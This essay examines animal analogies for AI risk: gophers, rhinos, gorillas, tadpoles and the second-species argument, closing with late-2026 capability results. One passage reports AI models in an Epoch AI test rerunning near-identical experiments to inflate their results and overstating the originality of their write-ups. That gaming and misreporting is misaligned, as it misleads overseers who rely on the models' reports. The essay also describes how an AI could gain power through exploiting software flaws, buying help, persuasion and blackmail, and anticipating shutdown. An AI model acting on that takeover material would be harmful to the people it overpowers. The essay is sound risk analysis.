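The first row involves a judgement call. A farmer who clears a forest takes land that the animals need, which could count as harm through use. But the farmer gains nothing from the deaths and would do just as well if the forest had been empty, so this report counts land clearance as a side effect, as it does the bulldozer. Counting it as use would make use the leading cause of decline both on land and at sea, but malice isn't the leading cause under either classification.

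A different way of measuring also changes the order. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the standard register of threatened species. As of October 2025, it classed about 48,600 of the 172,600 species it had assessed as threatened. *The Ravages of Guns, Nets and Bulldozers*, a 2016 article in *Nature* by Maxwell and colleagues, used an earlier edition to count how many of some 8,700 threatened or near-threatened species each cause affected. Overexploitation affected 72% and farming 62%; the figures overlap because most species face several threats at once. This doesn't contradict the IPBES result, which compared how much damage each cause did. But the count makes it hard to treat hunting, fishing and logging as minor threats compared with clearing land.

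Logging also shows that one act can cause two kinds of harm. The timber company uses the tree and doesn't care about the beetle living in it. The IUCN's scheme for recording threats allows for this. For hunted and trapped animals, it has separate codes for species people target for use, species they harm unintentionally while pursuing something else, and species they persecute or control. Persecution can include hatred, which some people feel for wolves and snakes. Persecution is a serious threat to some large predators but not one of the main causes of decline overall.

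The bulldozer example accurately describes perhaps the largest single share of the harm people do to wild animals, at least on land, but it describes much of the rest poorly. The evidence better supports the wider claim behind the example, that people destroy animals mostly without hating them.

### The West African black rhinoceros

The physicist Max Tegmark made the same point as Hawking did with the dam, but his example doesn't fit the bulldozer comparison. In a 2018 TED talk, he argued that people drove the West African black rhino to extinction because they were smarter than the rhinos and had goals that weren't aligned with theirs, not because they were "evil rhinoceros haters".

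Tegmark is right that hatred had little to do with it. Poachers tracked and shot the rhinos for their horns, which traders sold for traditional medicine in Asia and for dagger handles in Yemen. Surveyors who searched the animals' last refuge, in northern Cameroon, in 2006 found none, and the IUCN declared the subspecies extinct in 2011. The rhinos were killed because people had a use for them, not because they were in the way like the ants in the valley. They would have been much safer if nobody had noticed them, while the only hope for gophers in front of a bulldozer is that someone does.

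More recent work on other rhinos in South Africa comes close to testing the poachers' motives directly. Wardens there saw off rhinos' horns, which doesn't hurt the animals, so that poachers gain less by killing them. Someone who hated rhinos would keep shooting them. Kuiper and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that dehorning cut poaching by about 78% in the reserves they studied. Poachers still killed some dehorned rhinos, but the remaining stump of horn is valuable enough to explain this. In terms of the decision rule, the wardens lowered *g* and most of the killing stopped, as we would expect if the poachers were indifferent.

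The rhino also shows how little a law does without enforcement. International trade in black rhino horn had been illegal since the 1970s. A builder in Thurston County can't easily hide a subdivision from the county, but a poacher in Cameroon could expect to avoid punishment, and the horn was worth far more than most people there earned. Similar rules led to very different results because they changed *g* for the builder and barely changed it for the poacher.

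### Protection that comes late and costs little

Someone who finds the gopher story convincing can reply that Thurston County is weak evidence against it. The protection came after more than 90% of the prairie was gone, and too late to save the Tacoma pocket gopher. It is also cheap for the people paying, and the county commission's chair welcomed the plan partly because it would make building under the Act more affordable. The plan covers three gopher subspecies, a frog, a butterfly and a sparrow, but leaves out the other creatures that live in the county's soil.

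Most of this is correct. Even for the gophers, the results so far are modest. The recovery goal for the northern group of Yelm pocket gophers is two reserves that each hold at least 1,000 animals for more than 20 years. When LeGrande and colleagues reported in 2025, the group had one occupied site in conservation status, and it covered 11 acres. In the plan's third year, the county was still working out how to fund the long-term care of its reserves, and its latest purchases were plots of five to nine acres. The plan allows builders to develop almost three acres for every acre it preserves, though not every developed acre is good habitat.

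The reply is a strong argument against the hope that powerful beings will naturally come to look after weaker ones, but it doesn't show that they give weaker beings no weight at all. Some people in Thurston County will give up something for gophers, and because those people could use the law, gophers live on land that would otherwise have houses on it.

Another problem with taking comfort from the gophers is that the Endangered Species Act aims to keep kinds of animal in existence. The county's permit allows individual gophers to die under new houses as long as enough others live elsewhere. If two reserves hold a thousand gophers each for twenty years, biologists can call that group recovered. If an AI looked after humanity on the same terms, keeping a few thousand people in reserves would count as a success, whatever happened to the other eight billion.

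## Gorillas and whether greater intelligence brings power

The Mazama pocket gopher's future depends on decisions people make in courts and county offices, and the fate of gorillas likewise now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom observes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but that people dominate because they have cleverer brains. He argues that if machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way.

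Bostrom repeated the comparison on American public radio, in an interview that KVPR carried as *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side* (2015). The host asked why people couldn't just unplug a computer that misbehaved. Bostrom answered that this would work today, but a machine as smart as a person could anticipate it and take countermeasures. He said people's great advantage is that "we get to make the first move".

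The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, called this "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell says that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He defines the problem as whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. By this definition, gorillas would still have the problem even if they thrived for another million years, as long as their future depended on humans.

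Neither version depends on what people feel about gorillas. A gorilla is at the mercy of both the poacher who gives its welfare no weight and the ranger who may risk his life for it. Similarly, an AI that cared deeply about people could still rule them. The bulldozer argument assumes that the weaker party's welfare counts for too little to change the plan. The gorilla argument doesn't need that assumption, but its conclusion is weaker, because people could lose control of their future without dying.

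### The second species argument

The AI researcher Richard Ngo turned the comparison into a step-by-step argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle roughly the full range of tasks people can. Ngo calls his version the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He defends the claim that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all four of these things:

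1. People build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals conflict with what people want.
4. The AIs gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident in the first step, then the fourth, the third and the second, assuming in each case that the earlier steps hold. He gives no probabilities, but someone who shares his ranking might assign the four steps, in order, 95%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The chance that all four hold would then be 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 32%. That person would consider each step more likely than not but still expect at least one to fail, though a 32% chance of losing control of the future would be an enormous risk.

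Gorillas are evidence mainly for the fourth step, not for whether engineers will build superintelligent machines or what goals those machines will have. Even for that step, Ngo says the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people constrain the systems, and how well people cooperate with one another. He also says that humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to their intelligence. Equally intelligent apes without that drive might have left the gorillas' forests alone.

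In the opening essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the version of the argument he often uses when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. The premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is "That's scary." He admits that this is "very far from airtight logic". It assumes that greater intelligence would make the machines more powerful, and the gorilla comparison is meant to support that assumption.

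### Brains, culture and numbers

The timing is a problem for the claim that humans have power over gorillas because they have cleverer brains. People with brains about as large as ours have lived in Africa for at least 200,000 years, and for most of that time gorillas had little to fear from them. In *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape*, the economist Brad DeLong estimates that perhaps two million great apes were alive 75,000 years ago. Our ancestors made up between 10,000 and 400,000 of these, depending on which populations one counts. The difference between human and gorilla brains was probably about the same then as it is now, but the gorillas' fate did not yet depend on humans. Since then, humans have developed farming and guns, and their population has grown to eight billion.

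The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes the change to culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people are powerful because they learn from one another, so that skills build up over generations until they far exceed what anyone could invent alone. He draws on an experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning a solution by watching someone else.

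Henrich also tells of explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people there ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers began making their own, apparently without the preparation that removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills ate plenty of nardoo but grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills were intelligent, but they lacked knowledge that no newcomer could have worked out in a few weeks.

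Culture can't be the whole explanation, because a species also needs brains that can absorb it. Gorillas have lived near people with tools and fires for a very long time without taking up either. The premise that intelligence gave humans their power therefore holds if "intelligence" includes the ability to learn from others, and if we add that this ability took most of human history to make humans powerful. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that applies the same debate to AGI, describes cultural evolution as ordinary learning plus copying between individuals, so that what a person learns isn't lost when they die.

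The web developer Maciej Cegłowski, a critic of Bostrom's argument, concludes that a genius working alone can't do much. In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, suggests thinking of a building full of servers as a great many Einsteins rather than one colossal one. When one learned something, the others could learn it almost immediately. Ngo likewise expects copying and cultural learning among many AGIs to matter a great deal on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence.

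An AI could have most of what Henrich describes. Today's language models learn from a large share of what people have written down, though they miss unwritten knowledge, such as a machinist's feel for a lathe. A company with enough chips can start another copy of a trained model in minutes, and the copy has everything the original learned in training. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate.

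But people would keep that knowledge too, whereas gorillas never shared in human culture. Inheriting the knowledge would bring an AI level with people, and any further advantage would have to come from thinking faster or better, or from copies working together more closely than people do. Henrich's account makes it less plausible that one very clever machine would overpower humanity by thinking hard. It makes a large population of copies more worrying, because accumulating knowledge and growing in number took humans longest, and the copies would start with the knowledge and could multiply quickly.

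### The cat and the emus

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, published on his site Idle Words, Cegłowski offered some counterexamples to the claim that greater intelligence brings power. In one, Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, wants his cat to get into its carrier. He can study feline psychology for years, but he can't make the cat go in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski anticipates the objection that this is cheating, and replies that an AI would also start without a body, on a server, and would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. Einstein could use his hands, but his physics wouldn't help him, and the cat might successfully resist.

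MIRI replies that an internet connection is enough to trade stocks, rent computers and hire people, so an AI that wanted a reluctant cat in a carrier could pay somebody to put it there. It adds that people are easier than cats to influence by words alone, because they act on abstract ideas and can be persuaded, paid or blackmailed. This is a good answer to the point about bodies. But an AI that acts through people it hires still needs those people, which gives it a reason to keep them alive that humans never had with gorillas.

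Cegłowski's other example is the Emu War, in which, as he tells it, the birds adopted guerrilla tactics and inflicted a defeat "from which Australia has never recovered". The real campaign began in November 1932, when the Australian government sent Major G. P. W. Meredith to the Campion district of Western Australia with two soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. About 20,000 emus were eating and trampling the wheat there. The birds scattered into small groups when the soldiers opened fire. The soldiers also tried mounting a gun on a truck, but the ride was too rough for them to aim.

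The soldiers withdrew after about a week, came back a few days later and gave up for good in December. Meredith claimed 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, which is suspicious because it is exactly ten rounds per bird. The state had more success with bounties, and hunters claimed 57,034 of them in six months of 1934. Farmers also put up long fences. Mainland emus are still common, but settlers and sealers wiped out the smaller emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island in the early nineteenth century.

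Neither animal threatened human control. The government stopped shooting emus in Western Australia because the results weren't worth the ammunition and the embarrassment. Hawking's cat could keep out of the carrier, but it still lived in his house and ate what his household gave it. Bostrom and Russell claim that people decide what happens to gorillas, which can be true however many individual encounters a gorilla wins.

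MIRI also argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. But people could learn from their failures and try again because neither rats nor emus could punish them for failing. If an AI tried to seize power and failed, its developers could shut it down and study what it had done, so its first serious attempt might be its last. The emu example is therefore some comfort about an AI that is only slightly more intelligent than people.

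### Which abilities become power

In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Mike Brock (2026), who writes the newsletter Notes from the Circus, objects to a comparison he has heard on too many podcasts. He argues that the gorilla gives listeners a picture of helplessness without establishing which abilities would make people helpless. A guest starts with software that is better at some task, moves on to software that is generally smarter, and then to software that can pursue a future of its own choosing. By the time the conversation reaches extinction, the guest has used the word "smarter" to cover several separate claims.

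Brock points out that experts mean different things by intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, while Bostrom defines it as skill at finding means to ends. Brock wants to know what a machine could accomplish and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, raised a similar objection, calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. He calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees". Russell's answer is fair, since one side can dominate another without being ahead in everything. But it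 makes Brock's question more pressing, because it shows that some mental abilities bring no power.

The best answer to Brock is to name the abilities. MIRI makes a start by arguing that the abilities that make people better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines must be fairly general, since people did not evolve a separate faculty for marine engineering. It expects such abilities to help with strategic planning and inventing technology, which would in turn help win conflicts. The first two columns of the table follow MIRI's examples, and the third adds ways people could resist.

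| Ability | The power it could bring | How people could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Control of computers that belong to others | Finding and fixing the flaws first, with AI's help |
| Trading and doing paid work online | Money, rented computers and hired hands | Checking who is behind an account or a payment |
| Persuading and blackmailing | People who act for the AI or keep quiet about it | Requiring several people to approve important actions |
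| Research and engineering | Tools and weapons that opponents lack | Controlling the laboratories and factories |

These abilities also support one another, because stolen computers can run more copies and money can buy laboratory time. An AI could therefore plausibly get from skill at thinking to power over people who object. Whether it could actually gain that power depends on how far its abilities exceed people's defences, including the other AIs that people would have on their side. Someone who argues this way has met Brock's demand and no longer needs the comparison with gorillas.

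Brock also argues that a system can steer towards an outcome without caring about it, and that a machine's resistance to interruption doesn't prove that it fears death. He is right, but this makes little difference to the danger, because a system can defeat people without wanting anything in the way they do, as chess programs already show.

### The gorillas had no say

About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the human line "by pure chance", as Campanella (2024) puts it in *Which AI Risks Matter?* Those ancestors didn't design humans, train them or decide that they would be useful, whereas people can do all of these things with AI and can also decide not to build it. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and Bostrom acknowledges it when he says that people make the first move.

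Russell, too, acknowledges that the gorilla analogy is not exact, because gorillas didn't consciously design humans. He makes this point in Edge's *Defining Intelligence* after inviting readers to imagine being a gorilla and to ask whether their ancestors should have produced humans. For Russell, this difference changes the question from whether the stronger party always wins to why people would fail to control a machine they had built, and whether they can fix that.

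Russell's explanation is that engineers build machines to pursue a fixed objective, and people can't write down everything they care about. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food and family. In NZ Herald's interview with him, *Artificial intelligence*, he says that solving the King Midas problem would also solve the gorilla problem. He wants machines that try to achieve people's objectives but treat those objectives as uncertain.

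As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* explains, such a machine would treat an order as evidence of what its owner wants, and an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was doing something wrong. It would leave its off switch in the owner's hands because doing so best serves its own goal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the machine estimates an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance that the plan is worth −30. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets the owner, who knows which case is true, stop a bad plan, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8.

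The result depends on the machine doubting its plan and trusting the owner's judgement. A machine that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by leaving the off switch working, and would have a reason to disable it if it thought the owner might press it by mistake. The machine must also have the goal of achieving people's objectives, so Russell's solution to the gorilla problem amounts to building an AI that cares about what people want.

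Designing the AI may also help less than it seems, because developers have only limited control over the goals an AI learns. Even a designer with full control would face a hard choice. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants could have designed humans to suit themselves, and finds no design that would have fully satisfied them. In one of his fictional memoirs, a devoted human charges at an anteater with a spear, caring more about killing it than about his own safety.

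No single body decides for humanity whether to build such machines. Russell thought that halting development would be extremely difficult, because more intelligent systems have huge economic value. Several companies can each decide to go ahead even if most people would prefer that none did. Humans are still better placed than the gorillas' ancestors, who could not have foreseen the rise of humans.

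### A thousand mountain gorillas

Mountain gorillas live in two forest areas, one on the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, and the other in and around Uganda's Bwindi park. Surveyors estimated that 254 lived in the Virungas in 1981. They found 604 there in 2015 and 2016 and 459 in the Bwindi area in 2018, which gives the commonly quoted total of 1,063. In 2018 the IUCN moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered".

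This recovery took constant work. Rangers follow many of the groups every day, and vets remove snares and treat sick animals in the forest. In a 2011 study, the primatologist Martha Robbins and colleagues found that Virunga groups accustomed to people, which got the closest protection, had grown by about 4% a year over four decades, while the other groups had shrunk slightly.

Many of the people involved plainly care about gorillas, but gorillas also bring in money. Rwanda charges most foreign visitors $1,500 for a permit to spend an hour with a group, and shares part of its park revenue with nearby communities. A government that did not care about gorillas might still protect them for that income. Gleiser (2014), a physicist writing about Bostrom's comparison, describes gorillas as caught between poachers and conservationists. In 2007 gunmen shot several mountain gorillas on the Congolese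 side of the Virungas, and investigators suspected people in the illegal charcoal trade, who wanted the rangers out of the forest.

Grauer's gorillas, which live further west in Congo, have fared much worse. Researchers estimated their number at about 17,000 in the mid-1990s and about 6,800 in 2021, after years of war and hunting for meat around mining camps. The difference came from what people wanted and whether anyone could enforce the rules. Intelligence doesn't explain it, as with the two kinds of mink.

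The mountain gorillas are therefore good evidence that a species can do well while another controls its fate, which counts against assuming that losing control means extinction. But they don't weaken Russell's point about autonomy. People set the park boundaries and the number of tourists, and the gorillas had no more influence over these decisions when their population was growing than when it was shrinking.

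## Tadpoles, chimpanzees and the size of the intelligence gap

Gorillas are clever enough to learn from people and to get in their way. Some people who warn about AI expect a much wider gap between a superintelligence and humans, as wide as the one between humans and tadpoles. Like the gopher story, this comparison has no named author, and other people use ants or earthworms instead. Taken literally, it means that people could not follow the AI's reasoning, however patiently the AI explained it, and could do no more to stop the AI than tadpoles can do to stop someone draining their pond.

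### Measuring the distance between animals

The gaps between a tadpole, a chimpanzee and a person depend on what is measured. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain in 2009, and they estimate about 28 billion for a chimpanzee. An adult frog's total is commonly put at 16 million, and a tadpole has fewer. Washoe, the first chimpanzee to learn signs from American Sign Language, learned about 130. Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 words.

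Tadpoles can learn too, even from one another. Ferrari, Messier and Chivers reported in 2007 that wood frog tadpoles with no experience of salamanders learned to fear a salamander's smell after encountering it alongside tadpoles that already feared it.

| Measure | Tadpole | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | under 16 million | about 28 billion | about 86 billion |
| Words or signs | none | about 130, with training | about 42,000 |
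| Learning from others | which smells mean danger | how to crack nuts, over several years | anything in a library |
| Tools | none | stone hammers, sticks for catching termites | machines that make other machines |

Chimpanzees look nearly human if we divide the neuron counts, since a chimpanzee has at least 1,750 times as many neurons as a tadpole and a person has only three times as many as a chimpanzee. Subtracting them puts chimpanzees closer to tadpoles, because chimpanzees have only 28 billion more neurons than tadpoles but 58 billion fewer than people. Subtracting vocabulary sizes also puts chimpanzees much closer to tadpoles than to people, and we can't divide by a tadpole's vocabulary because it is zero.

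The psychiatrist Scott Alexander ran into the same difficulty in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He used the encephalization quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size of its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. Alexander didn't know whether to compare these scores by ratio or by difference. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and people by ratio (five times against three), but smaller by difference (two points against five).

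We also can't infer from neuron counts what it would take to leave people in the tadpole's position. A person has about 5,400 times as many neurons as a frog. A company with 5,400 employees has 5,400 times as many neurons as each of them, and it can do many things that no employee could do alone. But the employees can understand most of what the company does, and they can go on strike. An AI with thousands of times a person's computing power might relate to people more as that company does to its employees than as a person does to a tadpole.

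### Yudkowsky's line and Urban's staircase

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes two drawings he used in lectures. The first is a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, which is how intelligence looks to people who deal only with other people. In the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. The two humans are almost touching, and the chimpanzee is well behind them.

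Yudkowsky compares the design of brains. He notes that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Chimpanzees have them too, so these shared parts are no evidence that chimpanzees are far behind. People and chimpanzees do differ in brain size and wiring, and in what they can achieve. But if achievements count, the distance between Einstein and someone who never learned to read no longer looks tiny. In the version of the essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the drawing at a conference in 2006 and wanted Einstein "way off on the right". Both could be correct if Yudkowsky meant design and Hofstadter meant achievement.

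In *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Tim Urban (2015), who writes the blog Wait But Why, pictures intelligence as a staircase, with ants on a low step, chimpanzees higher up and people just above them. He says a machine only two steps above people would be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, and one near the top would be to us as we are to ants. He expects a machine that improves itself to climb faster the higher it gets, and says it might eventually climb four steps every second.

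Urban separates the speed of thought from its quality. A mind like ours that ran a million times faster would do a decade's thinking in about five minutes. He argues that a chimpanzee's brain would never match ours at any speed, because it lacks the parts that handle complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning. For example, he says a chimpanzee can see a skyscraper but can't grasp that people built it. This is hard to test, and chimpanzees do know something about building, since they weave a fresh nest from branches most evenings.

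The staircase vividly illustrates what a tadpole-sized gap would mean, but it isn't evidence that such a gap is possible. Urban chose to draw the steps at equal heights. Nobody has measured the step from chimpanzees to people in a unit that could also be used to measure how far a machine would have to go to be two steps above us.

### How hard each step is for a machine

People have drawn a forecast from Yudkowsky's line. If the least and most gifted humans are nearly equal in intelligence, an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range should pass the top very soon afterwards. There might then be almost no time between building an AI that can do simple jobs and building one that nobody can control.

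In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the pace of AI progress, rejects this reasoning. She argues that the smartest people's brains may be better instances of the same design, rather than better designs. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one with a broken fuel tank needs only an afternoon's repair to match the fastest, because somebody has already designed a fast car. But someone building a first car might match the slowest of these and still need two centuries of engineering to match the fastest.

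Harmful mutations could be the equivalent of the broken fuel tank. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability whether or not the human brain was hard to improve. We therefore can't infer much from the differences between people about how long a machine would take to go from a weak student's ability to a genius's. Grace's argument is about the pace of AI progress, not its limit, and she told a commenter on the essay that she thought AI far beyond human abilities was likely.

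Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data on games. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. One of his explanations is that the range of human intelligence really is enormous. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, a project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score would need another 45 at the same pace to reach Einstein's.

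As weak support, Alexander noted that brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in one sample of 46 men, and ranges from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The 450 difference among the men is roughly comparable to the 550 difference between the smallest of their brains and the largest chimpanzee brain. But brain size predicts intelligence only loosely among people. His explanation also worried Alexander, because if evolution raised our ancestors so far above other apes in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists.

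AI has improved much faster at mathematics than it did at chess. In October 2021 OpenAI reported that its best system solved 55% of a set of school word problems, while a small group of children aged nine to twelve solved 60%. Five years later, AI was proving conjectures that the world's best mathematicians had failed to prove. This progress was far slower than the leap some people expected from Yudkowsky's line, but it took about a tenth of the time that chess did.

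### Whether people have crossed a threshold

Some people doubt that any being could be to us as we are to tadpoles, however quickly AI improves. In *Why do people think humans are stupid*, a forum writer called DragonGod argues that somewhere between honeybees and humans, minds became "universal learners", able to learn anything that any mind can learn. People can use pen and paper or a computer to work with ideas too large to hold in their heads. On this view, a superintelligence would be faster and have a better memory, but it would have no ability as new as language was, and a person with enough time could learn whatever it knew.

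DragonGod anticipates the reply that an ant's nervous system might also be able to carry out any computation in principle. But nobody can teach an ant to do so, whereas people can learn how and even invented the idea. This real difference between people and tadpoles makes Urban's claim that we could never comprehend a superintelligence less certain than he suggests.

However, the condition "given enough time" matters a great deal. One commenter points out that AI systems are good at predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, which no person can do. A person could in principle work through such a program by hand, but if it needed ten trillion steps, doing one step a second without sleeping would take about 317,000 years, and the person might still not understand why the answer was right.

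Small advantages in reliability can also turn into large ones, even between minds that can grasp the same ideas. A commenter compares a mind that makes mistakes 5% of the time with one that makes them 0.000001% of the time. If every step must go right, the first has about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of completing a plan with 100 steps, while the second has a 99% chance of completing one with a million steps.

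In another reply, a forum user called tailcalled lists the subjects they know nothing about, from chemistry to political campaigning, and observes that an AI could be expert in all of them and work on millions of tasks at the same time. Experts in separate fields may never notice a connection that one mind with all their knowledge would see. Any copies of the AI would start with the same knowledge.

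The threshold for universal learning may not be sharp. One commenter asks at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner, and why someone ten points lower isn't one. If universal learning comes in degrees, there may be room for degrees above ours. Dave Lindbergh argues that we are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to build civilisations, because people built them almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they were clever enough to. DragonGod accepts that we may be "the dumbest universal learners" but insists that we are still universal learners.

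We may be unable to tell whether some concepts are permanently beyond us, just as a tadpole doesn't notice that it lacks algebra. The danger doesn't depend on whether such concepts exist. John Wentworth gives the example of a medieval lord facing someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord could learn the chemistry in a few months, but that wouldn't help him if his opponent blew up his walls first.

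### One ladder or many abilities

Yudkowsky's line and Urban's staircase both assume that minds can be ranked in a single order of intelligence. Kelly (2017), the *Wired* editor whose objection Russell answered with the chimpanzees' short-term memory, disputes this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence that they fall into a single order. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns. The duration is doubtful, but Clark's nutcracker, a bird, does find thousands of its buried seeds many months later.

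How well people do on such tests also depends on practice. In 2007 Inoue and Matsuzawa reported that, after seeing numerals on a screen for a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu could touch their positions in order more accurately than university students. Other researchers later found that people who trained for the task could match him.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop a similar view more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. There are many kinds of goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. They call human minds "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with errors that few people would make. A strange mistake therefore doesn't prove that a system is stupid,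 just as optical illusions don't prove that people are. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't prove that a system can cope with much else.

Invented scores out of 100 show why the weighting matters. The last column weights proofs at 40%, software at 40%, research direction at 20% and manual work at zero.

| | Proving theorems | Writing software | Choosing what to research | Working with one's hands | Equal weights | Computer work only |
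|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95 | 85 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Skilled person | 60 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 62 |

The person comes out ahead with equal weights and the AI comes out ahead on computer work, so there is no single answer to which is smarter. A tadpole would score zero on everything and finish last whatever the weights. People can therefore rank two minds without deciding how much each ability counts if one is ahead on all of them. A superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, would be ahead in this way. Brock argues more broadly in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts at all. Even if he is right, a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could exist, because one mind can be better than another at every task without either having a total amount of intelligence.

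Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that such an AI is unlikely and that people will keep some strengths for as long as their minds work differently from machines. They may be right, but those strengths have to be useful. Nutcrackers remember where they hid seeds better than we would, but this gives them no control over what happens to their forests.

Kelly's other argument is a bigger problem for Urban. Kelly writes that no amount of thought will reveal how a cell ages, because researchers have to run experiments and living things take time to respond. An AI might improve its own software in hours, but much of its knowledge about the physical world would have to wait for experiments.

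### Proofs and poor judgement in late 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in computer science. The result means that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving problems that most experts think have no efficient solution. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859, was settled with AI's help in November.

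*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new training method. The target was a method in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published it, but neither model had seen it.

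Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would make their results look better, and their write-ups made the methods sound more original than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better, but still fell short of the human method.

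Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect this combination, but it is hard to explain if intelligence is a single ladder. On that view, a mind that outdoes the world's best mathematicians should also outdo a few machine learning researchers at their own job. A plausible reason for the pattern is that developers train models by rewarding success. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof, but nobody can check as quickly whether a research direction was worth choosing.

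METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a similar split in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse on those that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, the forecasts are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

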